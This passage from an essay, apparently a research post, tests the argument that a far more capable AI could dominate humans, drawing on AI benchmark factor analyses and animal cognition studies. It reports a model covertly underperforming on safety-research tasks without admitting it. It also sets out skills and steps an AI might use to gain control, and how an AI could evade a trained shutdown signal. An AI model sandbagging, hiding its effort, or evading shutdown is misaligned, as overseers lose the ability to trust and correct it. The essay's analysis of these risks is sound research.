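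They think AI systems with uneven abilities are much more likely than a superintelligence that is better than us at almost everything, because a different architecture will probably leave us some advantages. They may be right, but we can't infer from this which advantages we will keep.

Part of their argument depends on how strongly different abilities correlate, because a single number loses a lot of information if those correlations are weak. They were weak among animals of the same species, but they are very strong among AI systems.

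### A common factor in AI scores

AI researchers measure ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If they treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, they can extract a common factor as they would for mice or magpies.

Three studies did this with recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026, which can list one model several times with different settings for how long it reasons. Zhu kept 421 entries, 96 of which had scores on all 12 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five core benchmarks.

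| Source | Test-takers with usable scores | Benchmarks | Variance explained by first factor or component | If benchmarks were unrelated (no noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 8% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |

All three figures are far above the roughly 40% typical of g in humans. The average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data is 0.79, compared with 0.185 between cognitive tasks in animals of the same species.

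Other analyses found more than one factor. Zhu cites one that found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, and another, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), that found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding when a factor is too small to count.

Zhu therefore also tested how much a single number leaves out, by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others. For four benchmarks based on paid professional work or multi-step tool use, a plain average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors predicted 81%. This improvement appeared with the best-fitting statistical methods but reversed with another family of methods. A single number therefore captures most of what these benchmarks measure, though probably not all of it.

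Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has turned the common factor into a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks behind it as 41. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Increasing capability from 145 to 150 should raise a model's score from 48% to 72% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope.

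Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an early version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in scores. They use a single number for simplicity, and write that it is "of course not the case" that this number cleanly captures a model's capabilities.

Unlike the comparisons of primates, this index has a unit, but that unit comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A different formula could keep every model in the same order while stretching some gaps and shrinking others. Both fixed points are also AI models, so we can't use the index to determine how many points separate a chimpanzee from a human, or whether GPT-5 is as far from us as we are from chimpanzees.

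### Why the scores rise together

Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce a large common factor. Krakauer found that a model's release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in its score, depending on the benchmark. If the figure were 60% for each of five benchmarks, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, every pair would correlate at 0.6. The first component would then explain (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 68% of the variance. An analyst would find this large general factor even if, among models released at the same time, skill at algebra had no connection with knowledge of law.

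Release date is only part of the explanation, however. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

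Model size and training compute probably explain much of what remains. Models released in the same month can differ greatly in both, and bigger models usually do better on most benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) concludes that the dominant factor in such analyses appears to be a proxy for model size. Tests of people have no close equivalent, because people don't differ in size by a factor of a thousand.

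Shared training data could have the same effect. Krakauer points out that companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. More of this text means more chemistry and more history, so a model trained on it will improve at both even if the two have no skill in common. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at and work to raise their models' scores on all of them. If a benchmark's questions leak into the training data, a model can memorise the answers.

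Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for why models improve at many skills together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world, companies have to pay for each skill separately, but they pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

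In Epoch AI's data, the first component explained about half the variance. A second, borderline component separated models that were good at computer-based work from those that were good at vision and mathematics. A colleague immediately recognised the first group as Claude models, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is weak evidence for the contingent world.

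Krakauer suggests that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models specialised for reasoning. But the later group has only four models. With so few, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance by chance even if the benchmarks were unrelated, so the 64% figure can't show whether the factor has weakened.

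The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are sampled. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. A sample that runs from GPT-2 to the models of 2025 is a bit like one that runs from lemurs to apes. Models released within the same few months could differ more in what they are good at, as animals of one species do.

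### Capability without generality

All these factors describe groups, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular model is a generalist or a specialist. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure of generality for individual agents, which can be applied to humans, other animals and AI, in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*.

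They plot an agent's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is high if the agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it. To calculate it, they first work out the agent's spread:

spread = √(2M − capability²)

M is the same area with each part multiplied by its difficulty. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

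Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Another solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can do algebra but not geometry. Both have a capability of 5. For the first agent, M is 12.5 and the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. For the second, M is 25 and the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2.

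Capability and generality did not always go together in real tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs could continue a series of letters. Two of the programs had high capability but less generality than most people, because they solved some hard series of one type but failed on easy series of other types. On a different test, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. In another, ten rats had to tell new smells from up to 72 old ones. Most of the rats had low generality, because they failed almost as often when there were few old smells as when there were many.

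On this measure, if two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one can solve every task that the other can. A single scale would therefore work for perfectly general agents, and premise 1 would hold among them. The premise becomes less accurate the more specialised the agents are.

To fit on one scale, agents also have to find the same tasks difficult. In one analysis of 419 programs that classify flowers, the most capable program was a neural network under one measure of difficulty and a much simpler statistical method under another. The difference in which tasks are difficult is far larger between humans and computers. Long multiplication is trivial for a computer and slow for a person, while tying a shoelace is easy for most people and hard for a robot. An AI that is perfectly general when tasks are ranked by their difficulty for the AI could therefore look erratic when they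 are ranked by their difficulty for humans.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 and small groups of people the same psychological tests. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the same versions of the tests as people did. For the other eight models, the pattern was unrelated to the human one or reversed. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and did almost perfectly when given a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several scored near zero on the hardest picture version. AI systems seem to fit fairly well on one scale with each other, but much less well with humans.

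### One model, two very different scores

In tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than people on one task and worse on another. It got 60.5% of puzzles right when it had to write the missing item in a grid of symbols, while nine people averaged 44%. But in a search for tokens hidden in boxes, it scored 63% when it saw the boxes as pictures, while 11 people who had a record of their moves averaged 98%.

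Comparing GPT-5 with people on each test is more informative than subtracting one percentage from the other, because the tests have different units and levels of difficulty. GPT-5 was about 16 points ahead of people on the grids and 35 points behind them on the boxes. The groups of people were small, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but it is hard to give GPT-5 one position on a human scale that fits both results.

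An advantage that people have over one model may disappear with the next. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 41% over three runs of the easier picture version of the token search. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 100% on that version and 79% on the harder one, where its results varied a lot between runs.

### Prompts, tools and willingness

AI scores, like animal scores, are hard to interpret because they can depend on things other than the ability being tested. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of dogs that seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects because the container that researchers used to move the reward distracted them. Language models had a similar problem with sums such as 100100100 + 999999. A model reads digits in chunks rather than one by one, and the chunks can split a long number in awkward places. When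 researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better at arithmetic.

The form of the question can change which model scores higher. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models their 200 grid puzzles in two forms. With eight answers to choose from, Grok 4 Fast got 69% right and GPT-5 got 54%. When the models had to write the answer, GPT-5 got 60.5% and Grok got 55.5%. The first gap is too large to be chance, but the second could be. The models also had different settings, because the researchers had turned off Grok's step-by-step reasoning after finding that it overthought the puzzles. On the test with hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 63% to 99% when a written description accompanied the picture, although the text added no information.

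A model's score also depends on its tools. A model that can run code will do long multiplication correctly, but may fail without it. Ho and colleagues note that many published scores come from tests in which models had different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it act. Some of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from their tools.

Willingness is the hardest of these variables to control. A chimpanzee that has just eaten may ignore a grape, but a researcher can at least test it again when it is hungry. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks that staff presented as research to make AI more capable, but only about 10% on matched tasks that they presented as safety research. The model didn't admit to doing worse work, though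 it could plainly do more than the lower score suggested. A low score on a dangerous skill is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill, unless the testers can show that it was trying.

### The species argument without a single scale

Kelly's objection is a good one against premise 1, but the species argument doesn't need that premise. An AI could still be better than humans at every skill that control depends on. "Far above" in premise 3 would then mean a large lead in each of those skills, and premise 2 would be that AI could gain such a lead.

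This version is compatible with nearly everything Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel say about uneven minds. Humans might always be better than AI systems at catching a ball or recognising a friend's mood. But chimpanzees are better climbers than we are, and squirrels are better at finding acorns, and neither advantage gives them any control over us. So even if Kelly is right that no machine will beat us at everything, machines could still gain control over us.

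There is no agreed list of the skills that control depends on. The following are plausible candidates, with the kind of result that would show an AI to be better:

| Skill | What would show that an AI is better |
|---|---|
| Predicting people and organisations | It forecasts their decisions more accurately than experts who know them well |
| Persuasion and deception | It wins people over or misleads them more often than skilled humans do, and is harder to fool |
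| Attacking and defending computer systems | It beats the best human teams at both |
| Carrying out long plans | It finishes projects that take months, without help, and recovers when something goes wrong |
| Gaining money, computing power and allies | It starts with the same resources as expert teams and ends with more |
| Coordination | Many copies working together outperform a human organisation with the same budget |
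| Technology and physical action | It gets new equipment designed, built and working sooner than leading firms do, using robots or hired people |

The human side in these tests should be a well-run organisation with computers and AI tools, because a person working alone is a much weaker opponent than a government or a large company. Some tests, such as attacks on a power grid, would have to be simulated because real ones would be too dangerous. Testers would also need to vary the prompts and tools and check that the model was trying. They would need to test every skill, even if the model did well at the others, because GPT-5's success with grids of symbols would have been a poor guide to how well it searched for tokens in pictures.

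A lead on all seven skills would be stronger evidence than any single index, but an AI might not need to lead on all of them. It could make up for poor persuasion with excellent hacking, for example. We would then again have to decide how much weight to give each skill.

Uneven ability offers some protection if control requires a skill that the AI lacks. Suppose that gaining control takes six independent steps, and that an AI succeeds at each of the first five 90% of the time but at the last only 20% of the time. Its chance of completing all six is 0.9⁵ × 0.2, or about 12%. If it improves only at the last step, to 90%, its chance rises to 53%. It could also pay a person to do that step.

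## Does greater cognitive ability bring control over others?

Chimpanzees are probably cleverer than the leopards that share some of their forests, but they don't rule the leopards, which sometimes eat them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses this case to object that premise 3 rests on a sample of one. Humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and dominate them, but the author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animals in a place wipe out their enemies or run the local ecosystem. Beavers flood whole valleys, though they aren't considered as clever as chimpanzees. The post suggests that some difference in kind separates humans from all other animals, and leaves open whether a similar difference will separate AI from humans.

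A defender of premise 3 can reply that it only concerns agents with far greater cognitive ability than others, and that the gap between a chimpanzee and a leopard may be too small. This is hard to check because nobody has a scale that measures cognitive ability in both animals. But we can look at whether greater ability brings success among animals in general, and at what humans could do when they already had large brains but few tools.

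### Ability and survival

If ability brought power, we would expect cleverer animals at least to live longer or leave more young. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species, most of them birds. In each study, researchers tested animals on skills such as learning, memory or problem-solving and then tracked their survival or reproduction. Of the 211 reported relationships between test scores and these outcomes, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant, 48 were positive, and 14 were negative, meaning that animals with worse scores did better.

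Counting significant results can miss real links when samples are small, and the review did not estimate how often that happened. If ability never mattered, luck alone would make about 5% of the 211 results significant, or roughly five in each direction, so 48 positive results are far too many to be due to luck. But journals have tended to prefer significant results, none of the researchers had registered their analyses in advance, and larger studies found significant links less often. More than two thirds of the significant links also came with a restriction, such as applying to only one sex. Ability probably helps a little in some circumstances, but it can also go with doing worse, as it did for the striped mice that were good at pulling lids off food wells and died sooner.

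Members of one species differ only modestly in ability, so comparisons between species may better test how much a large advantage helps. People have released many species outside their native range, and the results show how well different animals cope with unfamiliar places. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) report in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* that 343 of 446 mammal introductions produced a lasting population. Species with large brains for their body size succeeded more often. The estimated effect was 1.45 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.64, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to nearly twice the estimate. The number of animals released was a more certain predictor of success.

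Sol (2005), in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, had already found the same pattern in more than 600 introductions of birds. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found it in amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions. But the pattern does not always appear. In *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, relative brain size did not predict which parrots settled in the United States (p = 0.341), and the only significant predictor was the time since people first introduced the species. *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds* found that relative brain size also did not predict which birds live in seven European cities.

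It is also unclear whether intelligence explains the successes. The brain measure associated with settling in new places differs from the one that predicted primates' test scores. Absolute brain mass predicted the test scores, but it had no detectable effect in the mammal study (p = 0.84).

Studies of extinction give conflicting results. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione et al., 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. For their body size, the survivors had brains 83% larger in a simple comparison, 53% larger after adjusting for differences between orders (groups such as primates or carnivores), and 14% larger after correcting for the whole family tree. Most of the raw difference is therefore between groups of related animals. Giant sloths, giant armadillos and giant marsupials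 had small brains, but they also lived in the Americas and Australia, where large animals had no experience of humans. That inexperience may explain part of the apparent effect of brain size.

Among living mammals, species with larger brains for their body size tend to be more vulnerable to extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, analysed 474 species and found that those with relatively larger brains have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, so their populations recover more slowly from losses. They found no direct benefit of a large brain that would make up for this. In primates, a larger brain was also directly linked to higher extinction risk.

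The biologist Eric Abelson thinks people have changed what helps a species survive. In UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, he reports that over the previous 40 million years, doubling brain size considerably lowered the odds of extinction for most carnivores, though it made little difference to the largest ones. Today the other great apes, which do better than most primates on nonsocial tests, are all endangered, and their ability has not protected them from people with chainsaws and guns. A large brain seems to help moderately against ordinary natural hazards, but that is much less than control over other species.

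### When humans began to displace other animals

Humans are the one clear case of such power, so it matters when they acquired it. David Chapman writes in *Better without AI*, quoted in a reader's comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He thinks that technologies that made a significant difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of culture. If he is right, then for nearly all of their history humans had roughly their present brains but gained almost no power from them.

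The history of large animals suggests that human power is much older than that. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of land-living, plant-eating mammals that weighed at least a tonne. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. The losses came at different times in different places:

| Place | When most of the large animals disappeared |
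|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 years ago |
| The Americas | From 20,000–15,000 years ago, with some survivors until 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago |

Where no earlier human relatives had lived, all well-dated extinctions happened around or after the time *Homo sapiens* arrived. Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their relatives for longest, lost fewer species. The same animals or their ancestors had survived many earlier ice ages, which counts against the main rival explanation, climate. A global change in climate also doesn't easily explain why Australia's giant animals died out tens of thousands of years before New Zealand's.

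Genomes provide separate evidence. An animal has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. The more the copies differ along a given stretch, the longer ago they last shared an ancestor there. Recent shared ancestors are more common in small populations, so researchers can use a single animal's genome to estimate how large its ancestors' breeding population was at different times.

In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) estimated the past populations of 139 large mammal species that are still alive. In their overall model, populations shrank by about 3% between a million and 50,000 years ago, and by about 89% since. They also fitted a model of temperature and rainfall to the populations before 100,000 years ago and used it to predict later ones. The predictions were good up to 75,000 years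 ago and then became steadily worse. Of 32 models of the full period, the best used only the date when humans arrived in each region or, in Africa, became established.

The steeper decline began between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago on every landmass, which is probably too early for people to have caused it in the Americas. The American result is therefore weaker support for human causation than the worldwide pattern, although the dates may be wrong, because estimating them from genomes requires assumptions about mutation rates and generation length.

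Some researchers favour climate as the explanation for North America, as in the 2021 paper *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*. The climate changed and people arrived there within a few thousand years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate on that continent alone, and comparing continents is more informative. A lack of correlation with human population growth also doesn't rule out hunting, because a small, steady number of hunters can be enough to cause the declines.

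Slow-breeding animals are vulnerable to even modest hunting. Suppose a population of 10,000 mammoths can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters kill 3.2% a year. The population then shrinks by 0.2% a year. In 25 years it loses about 5%, which a hunter might never notice, but after about 4,600 years only one mammoth is left. A slow decline also fits the evidence from South America, where sites at which people killed large animals span about 10,000 years.

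Human power over large animals is therefore at least 40,000 to 50,000 years old, and Chapman's figure of a few thousand years is too low by a factor of about ten. It might be older. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, studied fossils from the last four million years and found that large carnivores, but not small ones, died out faster as the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) grew. The hominins may have driven carnivores off their kills, perhaps with thorny branches, which takes less skill than hunting. Shrinking forests explained the fossils equally well, but the team rejected them as the cause because forest cover has little to do with where large carnivores live in Africa today. Even if that is right, anything else about hominins that rose steadily over four million years, such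 as their numbers or the quality of their tools, would fit the fossils as well as brain size does.

Large brains did not make early humans safe. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* describes a human thigh bone from Morocco, about 500,000 years old, with a carnivore's tooth marks. The bone doesn't show whether the carnivore killed the person or found the body, but either way, carnivores were still eating humans long after the humans' ancestors had become the most intelligent animals in their environment.

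### Ability, culture, numbers and weapons

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and hunted very big animals, yet the wide wave of extinctions came only with the spread of *Homo sapiens*, so brain size and hunting skill were not enough by themselves to cause it. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to denser populations and changes in culture.

Weapons let people hurt dangerous animals with less risk of being hurt themselves. An unarmed person has little chance against a mammoth or a leopard, but a group using pits, fire and spears thrown from a distance can kill an animal that no predator could tackle. The animal also has no inherited fear of these weapons. People can use weapons without having the ability to invent them, so someone who could never have invented a rifle can still shoot the cleverest chimpanzee.

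Larger populations explain much of the power humans later gained over other animals. As people in the Middle East became more numerous and better organised over the last 10,000 years, they killed wild herd animals in large numbers and eventually brought several species close to extinction there. A lone hunter with the same brain and weapons could not have done this.

Culture connects all of these factors. It supplied weapons and the methods of getting food that let populations grow, and larger populations can retain more knowledge. Because the factors are connected in this way, it makes little sense to give each one a percentage. Individual ability made the rest possible, but human power kept growing long after human brains had stopped changing much.

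This evidence supports a narrower version of premise 3, in which an agent that far exceeds another in the relevant skills can gain power over the other if it also has the means. An AI could acquire the means much faster than humans did, because copies of it can supply the numbers and it could use knowledge and machines that people already have. But an AI's access to resources matters as well as its ability, because a very capable system without money, allies or equipment would be in a position more like that of early humans.

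The power to destroy is also different from control. The people who hunted mammoths presumably wanted there to be more mammoths. They could destroy the herds but couldn't sustain them, and probably nobody intended the result. In the same way, a more powerful AI could do enormous damage without ever trying to rule anyone.

### Sydney's cockatoos

How much control the more able side has depends a great deal on the biology of the other side. People exterminated mammoths, which they needed, but have never managed to rid their cities of rats. A rat population can replace heavy losses within months, so a method that would wipe out mammoths has little lasting effect on it.

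Control also depends on what the more able side is prepared to do. In Sydney, sulphur-crested cockatoos have learned to open household rubbish bins by lifting the lid with their beaks and walking along the rim until it flips over. Barbara Klump, Lucy Aplin and their colleagues reported in 2021 that residents had seen this in three suburbs before 2018 and in 44 by the end of 2019. The birds were learning it from each other. When residents put bricks on the lids, some cockatoos learned to push them off. Residents, who were also learning from each other, then tied heavy objects to the lids or wedged shoes and sticks in the hinges.

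The cockatoos can keep getting into bins because people have other goals besides keeping them out. A bin has to stay shut against a bird but open when a lorry tips it, and the lock should be cheap and quick to use every week. Residents could also poison the birds, but the law protects cockatoos and many people like them. Similarly, the number of wolves in Europe has risen by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s as people have become more willing to live with them. The cockatoos therefore show how well a less able animal can do when its opponent holds back, but very little about what would happen if people seriously tried to get rid of them.

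A more able opponent can lose to a less able one in some situations, even when it doesn't hold back. Another reader of the forum post gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point, the one who swerves loses 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. If one car's steering has visibly jammed, the other driver's best option is to swerve and lose 1 point, however clever that driver is. The driver who can't change course therefore wins. But this works only if a crash would be bad for both sides. A tank driver has no reason to swerve for a bicycle, so the less able side needs some way to make conflict harmful to the other.

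### Infants, cuckoos and domestic animals

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks the only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. At a conference in August 2025, he proposed that developers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would still care about people after it became much more capable than they are.

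The baby's hold over its mother works through her own motives. Its crying distresses her, and comforting and feeding it are rewarding. The baby did not design any of this. Natural selection did, for reasons that the biologist William Hamilton put into a formula in 1964. A tendency to help a relative spreads when

r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper, both counted in surviving offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child r is one half, so a sacrifice pays in evolutionary terms if it benefits the child more than twice as much as it costs her.

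An AI is not related to anyone, so this process will not give it maternal instincts. This is less of a problem for Hinton because the instinct, once it exists, works without relatedness. Adoptive parents, for example, love their children too. Developers would have to copy the motive, and unlike a baby, they have the chance to shape the parent beforehand. But training rewards only behaviour that developers can observe and measure, and it can produce motives they did not intend. GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so, though OpenAI had not set out to make it do this.

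Even if an AI could be made to care for people as a mother cares for her baby, people would gain care more than control. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and what it may play with. Parents constantly overrule small children for the children's good. Children also grow up and make their own decisions, whereas an AI might go on making people's decisions for ever. Russell's deferential machines would leave people with more say.

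Cuckoo chicks also get their way with more able creatures, so mothers and babies are not quite the only model. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird such as a reed warbler. The chick hatches blind and naked and pushes the other eggs out. The warblers then feed it until it is several times their size. Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed in the 1990s how one chick gets as much food as a whole brood. They put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about as big as a young cuckoo, in a warbler's nest, and the warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played the cuckoo's rapid begging call, which sounds like a whole brood of hungry chicks, the warblers brought as much as they would for a cuckoo.

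Warblers bring more food when the nest sounds hungrier. This rule normally serves them well, but the cuckoo chick exploits it. The chick's call is a product of generations of selection, not its own invention. Selection has also shaped the warblers, many of which now throw out eggs that look wrong, and cuckoos have evolved eggs that look more like their hosts'.

Developers could build a comparable reflex into an AI, for example by training it to stop when it receives a certain signal. This would be useful, but the warblers show why relying on it is risky. Any response that works against an agent's own goals creates pressure to get rid of it. Birds take many generations to lose such a response, but further training could weaken an AI's reflex much sooner if stopping reduced its reward. An AI that understood the reflex might also find a way to avoid the signal. Hinton's proposal has an advantage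 here, since a mother who loves her child doesn't want to stop loving the child.

Domestic animals have, in one sense, benefited from people. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, but there are now more than a billion cattle. Camels, too, have survived partly because people domesticated them. People feed these animals, treat their illnesses and keep predators away. Cats also have their own way of getting fed. Karen McComb and her colleagues reported in 2009 that some cats mix a high cry, similar in pitch to a baby's, into their purr when they want food, and that people find this purr more urgent than an ordinary one.

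Domestic animals owe most of this success to being useful to people, and they did not plan it. People chose which ones to breed, at first probably without any long-term aim, and favoured those that were easy to manage. Sol and colleagues note that domestic animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild ancestors. Domestic animals have gained very little control from their numbers. A dairy cow, for example, doesn't decide when she breeds, whether she keeps her calf or when she dies.

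People could try to make themselves useful to AI in the same way, by keeping some jobs that only they can do. That protection would last only as long as the AI had no better option. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as farmers replaced them with tractors, even though the animals could work as well as before.

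## Can a less able agent understand and check a more able one?

The farm horses that tractors replaced could tell when they saw a harness that work was about to start. They could not have understood why farmers were buying tractors, because they knew nothing about fuel or oat prices. A horse could judge some of what people did for it. It would notice that a sore hoof had stopped hurting after the farrier's visit, but not that a vaccination had worked, because it never caught the disease the vaccine prevented. It could get its owner to fill an empty bucket, but it could not ask for a better treatment for colic.

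Predicting what an agent will do, understanding its reasons, judging its results and giving it sensible instructions are separate tasks, and a less able agent may manage one and fail at another. Premise 4 covers several of these at once. Oversight depends mostly on judging conduct and results. Instructions matter too, because even an obedient AI will do harm if people ask it for the wrong thing.

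### What animals grasp of other minds

Someone who is mistaken is hard to predict, because they act on what they believe and not on how things are. Psychologists test whether children can make such predictions with the Sally-Anne task, which *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child must then say where Sally will think the marble is. Children pass tests like this only after about the age of four.

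Apes can't tell us where they expect someone to search, so Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tracked their eyes instead in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). They showed 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a film about a man and an apelike character called King Kong. In one version, the man saw King Kong hide in one of two haystacks and then went away. While he was gone, King Kong moved to the other haystack and then left altogether. The man came back and walked towards a point between the haystacks. Thirty apes looked at one of the haystacks as he approached, and 20 of them looked first at the one where he wrongly believed King Kong to be. In a second film, about a stolen stone in one of two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man wrongly believed the stone to be.

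Luck alone would produce a split as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, and a split as uneven as 17 to 5 about one time in sixty. The apes seem to have expected the man to search in the wrong place, though they knew it was empty. They may have done this without any concept of belief, by following a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that apes had repeatedly failed tests in which they had to choose food based on someone's false belief.

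A follow-up made the simple rule harder to apply. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues introduced 47 apes to a new screen. For about half of the apes it was opaque, and for the others it looked the same from a distance but could be seen through from close up. In the film, the man went behind such a screen while King Kong moved the object, so an ape could work out whether the man had seen the move only from its own experience with the screen. Apes that knew the screen as opaque spent more time looking at the box where he would wrongly search, and the others did not. But the groups did not differ in where they looked first, which had been the measure in 2016.

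Glances are a noisy measure even in people. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers in many laboratories. The adults' glances differed depending on whether a person knew something, but the toddlers' glances did not. Since toddlers grow up to understand beliefs, a weak result from apes could reflect a weak test rather than a lack of understanding.

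Pointing is easier to interpret than glancing. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025), three bonobos each sat across a table from a human partner, with three upturned cups between them. A second person hid food under one cup while the bonobo watched. A barrier either blocked the partner's view or had a window the partner could see through. The partner then waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was, before responding. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and more quickly when their partner had not seen the food being hidden. Their odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high, so a bonobo that pointed for a knowledgeable partner half the time would point for an ignorant one about 77% of the time.

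Catherine Crockford, who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect, and that she would like to see it in more animals. Tauzin (2025) offers a simpler explanation in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*. In the practice trials, the partner always saw the food and handed it over, so the bonobos learned that they didn't need to point. The test trials with a window looked almost the same as practice, but those with a solid barrier looked different, and a bonobo that didn't point in those got the food only a third of the time. In Tauzin's own experiments, which gave the apes no such practice, they did not adjust their pointing to help an ignorant partner. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, but that doesn't rule out learning during practice.

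Ravens provide a different kind of evidence because the other animal was out of sight. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) first taught ravens to look through a peephole at food in the next room. Nine birds then hid food while a loudspeaker next door played raven calls. With the peephole open, they finished hiding the food faster and went back to adjust it less often than when they could hear real ravens but every opening was shut. They behaved much as they did in front of a visible rival, but as a group they did not choose hiding places outside the peephole's field of view. The birds seem to have worked out from their own use of the peephole that another raven could see through it, but not which parts of the room it exposed.

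The ravens were dealing with their equals, so their success is little evidence about large gaps in ability. The apes were dealing with people, who are far more able at most things, and still predicted them to some extent. They could do this because the man's next move depended on who had seen what, something simple that apes and people share. None of the apes could have known why somebody would film a man looking for King Kong. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about predicting a more able agent, but much closer to the truth as a claim about understanding its reasons.

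### Signs that stop working

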